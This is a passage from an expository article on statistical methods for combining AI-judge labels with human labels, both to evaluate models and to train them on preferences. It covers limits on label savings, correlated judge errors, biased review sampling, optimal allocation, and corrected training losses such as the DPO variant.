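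The third benchmark, MT-Bench, has experts choose between two chatbots' answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. The theorem's condition does not hold here, so this result is weaker support for the theorem than it appears. A chatbot that wins half its comparisons scores 50 percent, while GPT-4 agreed with the experts about 85 percent of the time. For evenly matched answers, 85 percent agreement means an r of about 0.7 and a factor of 1.96, so GPT-4's ordinary mistakes limited the saving.

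Earlier studies of AI judges, which Dorner and colleagues review, found similar gains. With AI labels added, the human labels were rarely worth more than 1.5 times their number and never as much as twice. All these results come from older models, but the theorem depends only on how accurate the judge is relative to the model it grades. Newer judges therefore do not change its conclusion if the models they grade improve at the same pace.

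### Ways past the limit

The most promising exception is a task where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for example because the judge has a reference solution. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, a set of human labels combined with the judge's labels can replace a set of human labels up to 2/ε times as large. To replace 90 percent of the human labels, this factor must be at least ten, so the judge can make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the judge has to be right about 99 percent of the time.

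A judge can also be stronger than the model it grades in some subjects and weaker in others. When Dorner and colleagues split MMLU into its 57 subjects, Claude's judgements of the weaker GPT-4 reduced the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of two in six subjects, while GPT-4's judgements of the stronger Claude did so in none. The theorem also assumes that the answers people grade are sampled uniformly, so it doesn't cover designs where people grade some answers more often than others.

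Asking the judge for a probability instead of a verdict helps a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, this saved more human labels on MMLU. The savings slightly exceeded the factor of two when it judged a model that was 5 percent less accurate, but stayed below two when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

Pooling many tasks can also help when scores are graded. In Emmenegger and colleagues' audit of chatbots' election answers, learning from other tasks how the judge's scores translate into human ones narrowed the intervals. For pass-or-fail human grades, though, the proof of the factor-of-two limit already covers even the best possible translation of the judge's score. Pooling can bring a team closer to that limit without more labels for each task, but it can't raise the limit unless the translation uses information beyond the score.

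Another option is to choose a better judge. Gao and colleagues rank automatic metrics for machine translation by the share of human labels they would save in a paired comparison, averaged over all pairs of systems. When they repeatedly resampled their data, this measure closely tracked the real savings. The share is a squared correlation, so a metric with a correlation of −0.5 saves 25 percent of the labels, while one with a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9 percent. Even a metric that is consistently wrong is useful once people have measured how wrong it is. With few labels, the measure overrates poor metrics because a squared correlation can't be negative. With 20 labels, a worthless metric would score about 0.05 on average instead of 0.

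Dorner and colleagues point out that tuning the correction separately for each pair of models gives each model a slightly different score in each comparison, so the results may not form a consistent ranking. Model A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A.

### Judging research proposals

On harder judgements, the savings in human labels can be close to zero. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and for each pair a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

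The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, and the worst did so about 41 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match those preferences 77 percent of the time.

To convert agreement into savings, suppose each proposal in a pair is equally likely to come first, so that "first" is the right answer half the time, and that the judge also picks the first proposal half the time. With 60 percent agreement, both the researcher and the judge choose the first proposal in 30 percent of pairs. If their choices were unrelated, this would happen in 25 percent. The covariance is therefore 0.05, each set of labels has a variance of 0.25, and

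r = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2

For balanced labels, r is twice the agreement rate minus one. Here r² is 0.04, so using the judge reduces the variance by 4 percent, and 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's labels give as precise an estimate as 1,042 human labels alone.

| Agreement on balanced labels | Correlation | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 4% |
| 77% | 0.54 | 29% |
| 85% | 0.70 | 49% |
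| 95% | 0.90 | 81% |

Even the 4 percent saving is uncertain. With 92 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy is about 5 percentage points, and the real uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. An accuracy between 50 and 70 percent would mean a saving between zero and 16 percent. All the other models, including the worst, scored within two standard errors of chance. A model that reliably scored below 50 percent would be as useful as one that scored equally far above it, but with only 92 pairs, a low score is hard to distinguish from bad luck.

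Errors in the human labels also limit the savings. If two researchers agree 77 percent of the time and make mistakes independently and at the same rate, each picks the better proposal about 87 percent of the time. Even a judge that always picked the better proposal would then match one researcher's labels only 87 percent of the time, which gives an r² of 0.54 and saves about half of the labels. On the full set of pairs for the same prompt, before the researchers discussed them or anyone filtered them by confidence, agreement was only 53 percent, so no judge could predict those labels well.

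Some of the models' failures look fixable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web. More time and resources might improve both the AI judges and the human labels.

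### Why more judges don't average the error away

A majority vote of several unreliable judges can be more accurate than a single judge, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, and the two extra judges don't improve accuracy.

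Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Judges chosen for their accuracy are therefore likely to make the same mistakes.

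Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared the residuals with human ratings. For typical models from different companies, the residuals had a correlation of about 0.65. If k judges have equally variable residuals with a correlation of c, the variance of their average residual is

[c + (1 − c)/k] × variance for one judge

With c = 0.65, five judges reduce the variance by 28 percent compared with a single judge, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 35 percent. With the simple residual correction, the number of human labels needed would fall by the same percentages. Part of the 0.65 probably comes from errors in the human ratings, which affect every judge's residual in the same way and so don't average out when more judges are added.

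Adding more judges doesn't reduce a bias they all share, and that bias can affect some models more than others. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever that model had made a mistake.

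This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Models A and B are both right on those 80, and A is right on 5 more while B is right on 15 more. Measured against the judge's answers, A scores 95 because it repeats 15 of the judge's mistakes, and B scores 85 because it repeats only 5. Dorner and colleagues prove that the order always reverses when every model is right wherever the judge is. For such models, using human labels to correct the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by at most 11 percent.

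Unrelated mistakes do much less harm. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60 percent of the time on MMLU but made its mistakes at random, and it ranked the models almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B was right 79 percent of the time but got the ranking of the ten best models badly wrong.

Without an answer key, a team that looks only at how well its AI judges agree can easily mistake shared errors for reliability and conclude that it hardly needs human labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists and three AI models assessed individual criticisms from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. On whether a criticism was significant, the models agreed with each other at 0.83 to 0.88 on a scale that corrects for chance. Their agreement with a human expert was only 0.43 to 0.55, about the same as the 0.44 between two experts. The models seem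 to share a standard that differs from the human one, and the study could not determine which is closer to the truth.

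## Choosing which items people label

Correcting AI labels with human ones is reliable when people label a random sample. Many teams already have human labels, but for items that weren't chosen at random. Moderators review what the AI flags, senior staff settle disputes between two AI judges, and contractors label only short items in English. Correcting with such labels can make an estimate worse. A random sample can still give some items a higher chance of selection than others. If a team sets these chances in advance and accounts for them in the analysis, its estimate can be more precise than one from a uniform sample.

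### The identity for residuals

All the error in the difference estimator comes from the average residual among the human-labelled items, so Meng's identity for the error of an average applies with the residual as the value of interest, a step that Meng takes in the 2022 commentary for the errors of a prediction model:

error = average residual of labelled items − average residual in the pool = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ_e

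Here f is the share of the pool that people labelled, σ_e is the standard deviation of the residuals, and ρ is the correlation across the pool between whether an item has a human label and its residual.

Suppose people label 1,000 of a million items, σ_e is 0.2 and ρ is 0.005. The error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.2 = 0.032, or 3.2 points. A random sample of 1,000 would have a standard error of 0.2/√1,000, or 0.6 points. The 1,000 labels are therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 40, which would have a standard error of about 3.2 points.

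A modest difference in how often people label different items can produce a correlation of this size. Among the million chatbot transcripts, the AI flagged 8.2 percent as unsafe. Suppose people would agree with 62.5 percent of the flags and find 1.09 percent of the other transcripts unsafe, so the true share is 6.1 percent. The average residual is then −0.375 for flagged transcripts and 0.011 for the rest. If reviewers are 2.2 times as likely to label a flagged transcript as an unflagged one, flagged transcripts make up 16 percent of the labels instead of 8 percent, and ρ is −0.005. The simple correction gives 3.0 percent, less than half the true share, with a nominal 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 4.6 percent.

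### Flagged, disputed and convenient items

If reviewers see only flagged transcripts, the simple correction subtracts 37.5 percentage points from 8.2 percent and gives an impossible unsafe share of −29 percent. Counting only the flags that reviewers confirm gives a more plausible 5.1 percent, but this omits about 10,000 unsafe transcripts that the AI passed, and reviewing more flags will never find them. If an update to the AI made it miss twice as many, the figure would fall to 4.1 percent and the chatbot would seem to have become safer.

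If people review only the items on which AI judges disagree, they will miss the items on which the judges all make the same mistake. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) used three language models to classify the stated purposes of grants to US universities. All three differed from the human label on 3.8 percent of the sampled texts, compared with the 0.2 percent expected if their errors had been independent.

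Choosing items because they are easy to label can have the opposite effect. If contractors label mainly short transcripts and the AI over-flags mainly long ones, the average residual in the labelled set will be close to zero, so the correction will be too small.

Mozer recommends checking whether the prediction errors in the labelled set represent those in the whole pool. The team can easily check part of this, because it has AI labels for everything and would notice that 16 percent of the labelled transcripts had flags, compared with 8 percent of the pool. But it does not know the prediction errors for unlabelled items. Meng similarly warns that a lack of correlation among the observed cases is little evidence about the unobserved ones.

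### Repairing a biased set of labels

The tuned correction would have given the right answer, 6.1 percent, when reviewers favoured flagged transcripts, because it weights the flagged and unflagged parts of the pool by their true sizes. This works only if reviewers' choice of transcripts within each part is as good as random. If they chose the flagged transcripts that users had complained about, they would probably confirm more than 62.5 percent of them, and the estimate would be too high.

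A doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are right. Meng explains this by noting that a correlation is zero when either variable is constant. Even if both the weights and the predictions are wrong, the estimate is unbiased if their remaining errors are unrelated. Meng therefore suggests including each item's estimated chance of selection as a variable in the prediction model.

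Sometimes an analyst knows the direction of the bias but only roughly how large it is. For this case Meng proposes discarding some of the overrepresented answers at random. Suppose 60 percent of respondents say yes, and people who would say yes are somewhere between 1.2 and 1.8 times as likely to respond as the others. Keeping all the "no" answers and 70 percent of the "yes" answers lowers the estimate to 51.2 percent:

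| Ratio of response rates | True share | Error of full sample (points) | Error after discarding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 55.6% | +4.4 | −4.3 |
| 1.5 | 50.0% | +10.0 | +1.2 |
| 1.8 | 45.5% | +14.5 | +5.8 |

The bias shrinks across the whole range, but the sample also shrinks by 18 percent. Meng offers this as an idea to explore, and it depends on the assumed range being right. A team with labels from user complaints could use it, but a new random sample would be more reliable.

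### Uneven sampling with known chances

If the team controls the selection, it doesn't have to guess. Let π_i be the chance that people label item i. The weighted version of the correction is

estimate = (1/N) Σ_all F_i + (1/N) Σ_labelled (Y_i − F_i)/π_i

where F_i is the AI label and Y_i the human one. Item i contributes its residual divided by π_i, but only with probability π_i, so on average it contributes exactly its residual. This is inverse-probability weighting with known chances, so the estimate is unbiased as long as none of them is zero.

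Suppose the team draws 500 flagged transcripts and 500 unflagged ones. Each labelled transcript stands for 164 in the first group and 1,836 in the second. Reviewers would find about 187.5 false alarms and 5.4 misses on average, so the correction is

(−187.5 × 164 + 5.4 × 1,836) / 1,000,000 ≈ −2.1 points

and the estimate is 6.1 percent. Half the labels came from a twelfth of the pool, yet there is no bias, and the standard error is 0.46 points, compared with about 0.54 for the tuned correction with a uniform sample.

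A team that has already reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen flagged transcripts can keep those labels. Labeling 500 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts as well would bring the standard error to 0.44 points.

### Neyman's allocation

How should the team divide its labels? Suppose group g contains a share W_g of the pool, its residuals have a standard deviation of σ_g, and people label n_g of its items. The variance of the corrected estimate is the sum of W_g²σ_g²/n_g. For a fixed total, this is smallest when moving one label between groups makes no difference, which happens when W_g²σ_g²/n_g² is the same for every group. So

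n_g is proportional to W_g × σ_g

Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934. Mozer restates it for AI labels as labelling more where the prediction errors vary most.

Suppose 90 percent of the items have a residual standard deviation of 0.1 and the other 10 percent have one of 0.5. The products are 0.09 and 0.05, so the small group should get 0.05/0.14, or 36 percent, of the labels. With 1,000 labels:

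| Share of labels for the small group | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of proportional labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (proportional) | 0.58 | 1,000 |
| 36% (Neyman) | 0.44 | about 1,730 |
| 50% | 0.46 | about 1,600 |
| 80% | 0.66 | about 780 |

Neyman's allocation reduces the variance by 42 percent. Missing the optimum slightly raises the variance only a little, but a team that uses 80 percent of its labels on the difficult items gets a higher variance than if it had ignored difficulty. The reduction in variance is proportional to how much the group standard deviations differ, so the allocation doesn't help if the AI's errors vary equally in every group.

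For the transcripts, the standard deviation is 0.48 among those the AI flagged and 0.10 among the rest. Under the rule, only 29 percent of the labels go to flagged transcripts and 71 percent go to unflagged ones, almost the reverse of what most review teams do. The unflagged group gets more labels because it is eleven times as large, even though misses are rare. The standard error falls to 0.43 points, so the 1,000 labels give the same precision as about 3,150 random human labels used without the AI, compared with 1,970 under uniform sampling.

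The correction helps less when the AI labels have already been used to divide the pool. Before sampling, Koomullil grouped the grant texts by the labels that the models and a rule-based classifier had given them. Adding a calibrated prediction then narrowed the interval by only 3 percent. In a simple random sample of texts, the same prediction would have cut the variance by a factor of seven.

### Dividing respondents among survey questions

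Companies that add language-model predictions to their surveys face a similar choice. They can cheaply predict answers to every question, but have to divide a limited number of human answers among the questions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) shows that if every question matters equally and every answer costs the same, the number of human answers to a question should be proportional to √A, where A is the variance that remains in people's answers to that question after the tuned correction. A question that matters four times as much gets twice as many answers, and one that costs four times as much to ask gets half as many.

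For a new survey, nobody knows A before people answer. Ye and Yoganarasimhan predict it from the wording of the question, using a regression fitted to earlier questions that both people and the model had answered. They tested this on 68 behavioural-economics questions, for which a language model had imitated each respondent from a written profile, and on 133 questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. The table shows how much the mean squared error fell, compared with dividing the human answers equally and not using the model:

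| Survey | Equal division, tuned correction | Division by predicted A | Division by true A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 behavioural questions | 3.6% | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| 133 election-study questions | 1.5% | 10.5% | 17.1% |

Most of the gain came from moving respondents between questions. The best tuning parameter was zero, meaning the predictions didn't help, for 26 of the 68 questions and 40 of the 133. This suggests that much of the gain has little to do with AI. For the average behavioural question, the correction removed only about 4 percent of the variance, so A was close to the ordinary variance of people's answers. Allocating respondents among questions using that variance alone would probably give much of the same improvement, although Ye and Yoganarasimhan report that their rule does better.

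The model's accuracy was a poor guide to which tasks most needed human answers. Of the 14 types of behavioural task, anchoring (how an arbitrary number influences people's estimates) ranked fourth for model accuracy but had the fifth-highest A. On anchoring, the model came close to the average answer but didn't predict who would answer high or low.

A bad prediction of A makes the results less precise but doesn't bias them. If every prediction is within a factor of two of the true value, the total error is at most 12.5 percent above its minimum. That increase is small, but it could cancel most of the gains in the table.

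Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, estimate A during the survey instead. They start with three human answers per question. One more answer to a question that already has n reduces that question's variance by about A/n², so they collect each new answer on the question where this reduction could plausibly be largest. They use a high estimate of A because three people may agree by chance, and a question that wrongly looked easy might otherwise get few further answers.

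In simulations with 100 questions, this method matched the accuracy of equal division with 18 to 23 percent fewer human answers. On the real 68-question survey, it saved at most 4.5 percent. Difficulty varied less there, and equal division was already only about 10 percent worse than the best possible allocation.

### Choosing items one at a time and stopping early

When estimating a single average, researchers can also use the labels collected so far to choose which items people label next. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) sample items uniformly until they have at least 30 human labels. They then fit a model that predicts the standard deviation of an item's human label from the item's features and AI scores. They send each new item to a person with a probability proportional to this prediction,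 subject to a minimum. The way they set these probabilities changes as labels arrive, but they set each one before anyone sees that item's human label, so inverse-probability weighting still removes the bias.

Their method also lets a team stop labeling as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Ordinary 95 percent intervals don't allow this, because their guarantee holds only if the sample size doesn't depend on the results. Gao and colleagues imagine a gambler for each possible value of the average, who starts with $1 and bets against that value on each successive item. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The interval consists of the values whose gamblers have not reached $20, and the team can check it after every item.

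On votes from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method that also allows early stopping. But a team that decided in advance to collect 385 random human labels, without any AI, would get an ordinary interval at least as narrow. In a simulation with a budget of about 2,000 labels, the interval averaged 5.4 points wide when the team could stop at any time and 3.4 points when it was calculated only once, at the end. Because width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, the option to stop early widened the interval as much as losing 60 percent of the labels would. That option makes sense mainly when a team can't tell beforehand how many labels it will need.

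Choosing the items contributed only part of the saving. When Gao and colleagues changed only how items were selected in the simulation, adaptive selection needed 10 percent fewer labels than uniform selection to reach a width of 6 points.

### When the model's stated uncertainty misleads

In the same simulation, choosing items for people to label by the AI judges' uncertainty did no better than choosing uniformly at random, and choosing them by how much the judges disagreed did markedly worse. The items whose human labels were hardest to predict shared a feature that barely affected the judges' scores, so the judges were mostly uncertain about other items.

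In the earlier example, suppose the AI's confidence is low for a tenth of the items, but those items are no harder than the rest. Giving them 36 percent of the labels raises the variance by 29 percent compared with proportional allocation. The estimate is still unbiased, but the team has in effect wasted about 220 of its 1,000 labels.

False confidence is more dangerous. Suppose the AI is sure about half of a million transcripts, so the team has people check only ten of those. If 1 percent of them are unsafe and the AI missed every one, the ten have a 90 percent chance of including none. The estimate is then half a point too low, and the team can't tell from the labels. If reviewers find one, it stands for 50,000 transcripts and adds 5 points to the estimate. The estimate is right on average but almost never close, and the usual confidence interval is far too narrow most of the time. Giving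 each of these transcripts at least a 1 in 2,500 chance of review would take about 200 labels and turn up two misses on average.

Koomullil ran into both problems with the grants, when using 121,070 distinct descriptions of purpose to estimate how much of $126.4 billion went to research. People had labelled 651 of the descriptions, and Koomullil compared ways of choosing which of those labels to use. The best rule selected texts in proportion to their dollar value times the predicted size of the residual. With 100 labels, including those used to learn to predict the residuals, its root mean squared error was 42 percent lower than that of selecting by dollar value alone. Selecting by dollar value alone would take about three times as many labels to reach the same error.

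The gain nearly disappeared when the penalty used to fit those predictions was at its strongest. In a related test with uncalibrated predictions, the rule did worse than selecting by dollar value. Without a minimum chance of selection for each item, its intervals missed the true total too often. Adding a minimum made the intervals include the true total more often, and it reduced but did not eliminate the loss from bad predictions.

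## Training on preferences labelled mostly by AI

A team measuring a model's pass rate can use an AI judge that makes many mistakes, as long as humans also label a random sample to estimate the judge's average error. If the team trains on the AI labels instead, some errors that would make an estimate badly wrong do no harm, while others that average out to zero change what the model learns. Training also changes the model's answers, so human labels collected beforehand become less relevant as training continues.

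### Two early experiments

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used crowdworkers to compare how helpful answers were (135,296 comparisons) and a language model to compare how harmless they were (182,831 comparisons). For each harmlessness comparison, they showed the model two answers to a harmful request and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer being better. They trained a single reward model on both sets of comparisons, 57 percent of which came from AI.

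Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained entirely on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness. But the test favoured the AI labels. When the human labels on harmlessness were collected, crowdworkers tended to reward evasive answers, whereas for the final test they were told to prefer answers that explained why the assistant objected.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison at Google. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from the language model PaLM 2 Large, then used each to train a much smaller model. People judged the results:

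| Outcome | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

People who compared the two trained models directly had no clear preference on summaries or helpfulness. Lee and colleagues also combined human and AI labels, but this did no better than human labels alone.

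These were fairly simple tasks. Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of AI-generated data with human data in *Under the Surface* and found that the AI often missed nuances, particularly in complex preferences. Models trained on the AI-generated data performed worse. Liu and colleagues' 2026 review reports that many systems still use some human supervision to maintain quality. Developers can also do without preference labels where answers can be checked automatically.

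### Why a weak judge can be good enough for training

PaLM 2 Large agreed with people on 78 percent of the summary comparisons. Lee and colleagues also tried PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which was the same size as the model they were training and agreed with people on only 63 percent. With balanced labels, 63 percent agreement means a correlation of about 0.25, so using the smaller judge's labels to help estimate an average would save only 6 percent of the human labels. Yet people preferred the model trained on those labels to the starting model 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the model trained on the larger judge's labels, a difference that was not statistically significant.

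Random errors explain how this can happen. If people prefer answer A with probability p, and a judge flips a share q of their labels at random, A wins with probability

q + (1 − 2q) × p

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, A still wins 58 percent of the time. The preference is much weaker, but a reward model trained on enough such labels will still rank A first. A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, since only differences in score matter.

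Errors do more damage when they are related to a feature of the answers. Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers 55 percent of the time and an AI judge does so 70 percent of the time. In the reward model's units, the longer answer's advantage is log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 under the judge's labels but only log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 under people's labels. A model trained on the AI labels will learn to write at length, though people care much less about length. A judge that favours flattery causes the same kind of problem.

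If the order of the answers is random, this bias cancels out in the average residual. The longer answer comes first in half the pairs. Counting a preference for the first answer as 1 and for the second as 0, the average residual is −0.15 when the longer answer is first and +0.15 when it is second. The overall average is zero, so correcting the average label would change nothing.

### A corrected training loss

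In February 2026, two groups proposed much the same solution, which is to apply the difference estimator to the training loss instead of to the average label. Xia and colleagues did this for language models, and Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did it for image generators in *DeDPO*.

In Direct Preference Optimization, which needs no reward model, let x measure how much more strongly the model favours the first answer over the second than it did before training, multiplied by a constant that controls how far the model may drift. If the label Z is 1 when the first answer is better and 0 otherwise, the loss for that pair is

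loss(Z) = log(1 + e^x) − Z × x

With AI labels F_i on all N pairs and human labels Y_i on a random sample of n, the corrected loss is

(1/N) Σ_all loss(F_i) + (1/n) Σ_sample [loss(Y_i) − loss(F_i)]

For any fixed model, this is an unbiased estimate of the loss that human labels on every pair would give, however poor the AI labels are. The proof is the same as for an average. Because the loss is a straight line in Z, the second term simplifies to

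−(1/n) Σ_sample (Y_i − F_i) × x_i

So the correction depends on whether the residuals are related to what the model is learning. In the length example, if a model has x = 1 when the longer answer comes first and x = −1 when it comes second, the correction is +0.15, which penalises the model for favouring length. The corrected loss is lowest when x is 0.20 for the longer answer, the same as with human labels. If the AI and people disagree on a quarter of the pairs, estimating this correction from 1,000 human labels gives a standard error of about 0.015.

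A language model can learn a great many features besides length, and the same human labels have to correct for all of them. Pham and colleagues show that the corrected loss is equivalent to replacing the label of each human-labelled pair with

F + (N/n) × (Y − F)

If people label a quarter of the pairs, this target is 4 where the AI wrongly preferred the second answer and −3 where it wrongly preferred the first. A model that can memorise individual pairs can then reduce the loss without limit by making x more and more extreme on those pairs. So although the loss is unbiased for a fixed model, it can still be misleading when training chooses the model that minimises it. Pham and colleagues also warn against letting a model label its own training pairs, because an AI that has learned the human labels will mostly agree with them, which leaves little to correct.

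### Tests of the corrected loss

Xia and colleagues started with complete sets of preference labels and created artificial AI labels by flipping 40 percent of them at random. They restored the original labels for a random fifth of the pairs. In a more realistic test, a small language model supplied the AI labels and a larger one took the place of people, and the two agreed on 62 percent of pairs. The table shows how often automatic judges preferred the trained model's answers to a reference:

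| Task and type of error | Plain loss | Corrected loss | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55% | 67% | 68% |
| Dialogue, small model's errors | 72% | 79% | 84% |

The correction closed between 77 and 92 percent of the gap when the errors were random, but only 60 percent when they came from a real model.

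It isn't clear how much the AI labels contributed, because Xia and colleagues compared the corrected loss with the two alternatives in the table but not with training on the correctly labelled fifth alone. When 40 percent of balanced labels are flipped at random, the residuals have a variance of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the human labels, so the simple correction would estimate an average less precisely than using the human labels alone. The same may be true for training, in which case most of the improvement came from no longer treating bad labels as good ones.

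Pham and colleagues did include a model trained only on the human labels. They used 5,000 pairs of images, with human labels on 1,250 and labels from the AI model Qwen on the rest. Qwen agreed with people on just over 80 percent of pairs. They trained two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and scored the results with PickScore, an automatic measure trained on human preferences:

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
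|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, plain loss | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected loss | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

With the plain loss, the extra AI labels made little difference, but with the corrected loss they helped about as much as the same number of extra human labels. On a second dataset, all four training methods scored within 0.08 of each other for each generator. Even quadrupling the human labels hardly helped there, so the correction had little room to help.

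Adding still more AI labels made the plain loss perform worse. With about 1,200 human labels, its score on the older generator peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, when people had labelled only about 1 percent of the pairs. The corrected loss stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. This resembles the big data paradox, because AI labels increasingly outweigh the human ones unless the loss treats the two differently.

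Pham and colleagues also tried labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about half the time, no better than chance. Such labels should add nothing to the 1,250 human ones. They added nothing on the newer generator, where the corrected loss scored 22.57 with or without them. The result on the older generator is hard to explain, because the corrected loss scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels, almost the same as with Qwen's. Some of that gain must have come from something other than the information in the AI labels, such as chance variation between training runs or a side effect of giving the human labels more weight.

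An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the newer generator trained with the corrected loss to the one trained on 5,000 human labels, by about 57 percent to 27–31 percent on general preference and visual appeal. PickScore rated the two almost equally. Gemini may have some of the same preferences as Qwen, so a comparison by people would be more convincing.

### Sending people the likely mistakes

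A team can also try to find and fix the wrong labels instead of correcting the loss. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They then looked for pairs where the reward model gave the higher score to the response GPT-4o had rejected. The labels on these pairs are probably wrong, because they conflict with the patterns in the rest of the data. The method automatically reverses the labels where the score gap is largest and sends the next group to people. It then trains a new reward model, leaving out doubtful AI labels and counting each human label four times, and repeats the process.

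The researchers used 161,000 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness from Anthropic and 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People's labels covered 6 percent of the first dataset and 7 percent of the second, or about 9,700 and 6,500 pairs. The reward model's accuracy on new comparisons rose from 75 to 90 percent on the first and from 79 to 88 percent on the second. Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with the starting model's:

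| Labels used for training | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with 6–7% replaced by random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels did better than a full set of human ones, but a model had altered some of the "human" labels in this experiment. The researchers trained a reward model on the full human set and reversed the labels that contradicted its predictions, which were 25 percent of the dialogue labels and 20 percent of the summary labels. They then revealed the existing label for each example the method selected, instead of collecting new ones. They reversed labels because people had made many mistakes in the original data, and training on the cleaned labels did give better results.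 But the method was then partly learning to match another reward model's predictions, which is probably easier than matching people's judgments, so its accuracy would probably be lower with real labellers.

Replacing randomly chosen AI labels with human ones also had little chance of helping. If the AI is wrong on a quarter of pairs, replacing 6 percent of its labels at random corrects only 1.5 percent of all the labels. A corrected loss would also have used those human labels to estimate the AI's errors on the remaining pairs, but Xu and colleagues did not test one.

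Finding the mistakes was not enough. In a separate test with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the full method reached 87.7 percent accuracy on the dialogue data after five rounds. When it neither counted human labels four times nor left out doubtful AI labels, it reached 75.8 percent, almost the same as with no human labels (75.7 percent).

*Targeting Misalignment* describes a related method that collects human feedback where the reward model and the language model being trained disagree most. The researchers report better results on two alignment tasks, even when the reward model was biased. Like Xu and colleagues' method, this one can miss errors that the models share. If the AI labels consistently favour longer answers, the reward model will learn the same preference, and those labels will not look unusual.

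### Datasets with a guaranteed error rate

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method that lets a team decide in advance what share of wrong labels it will accept. An AI labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. Experts check a random sample, which the team uses to estimate how many errors the dataset would contain if it kept every AI label below a given uncertainty cutoff. The method raises the cutoff until an upper confidence bound on the errors reaches the team's limit, and experts label every item above the cutoff. With a limit of 5 percent and 95 percent confidence, at most 5 percent of the labels will be wrong in at least 95 percent of repetitions of the procedure.

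For three text tasks with GPT-4o and one image task with an older vision model, experts still had to label most of the text:

| Task | Errors with AI labels only | Share labelled by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 19% | 82% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 25% | 72% |
| Political bias of articles | 38% | 86% |
| Objects in images | 22% | 40% |

When the researchers trained a second model to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article, the experts' share of the political-bias labels fell from 86 to 58 percent.

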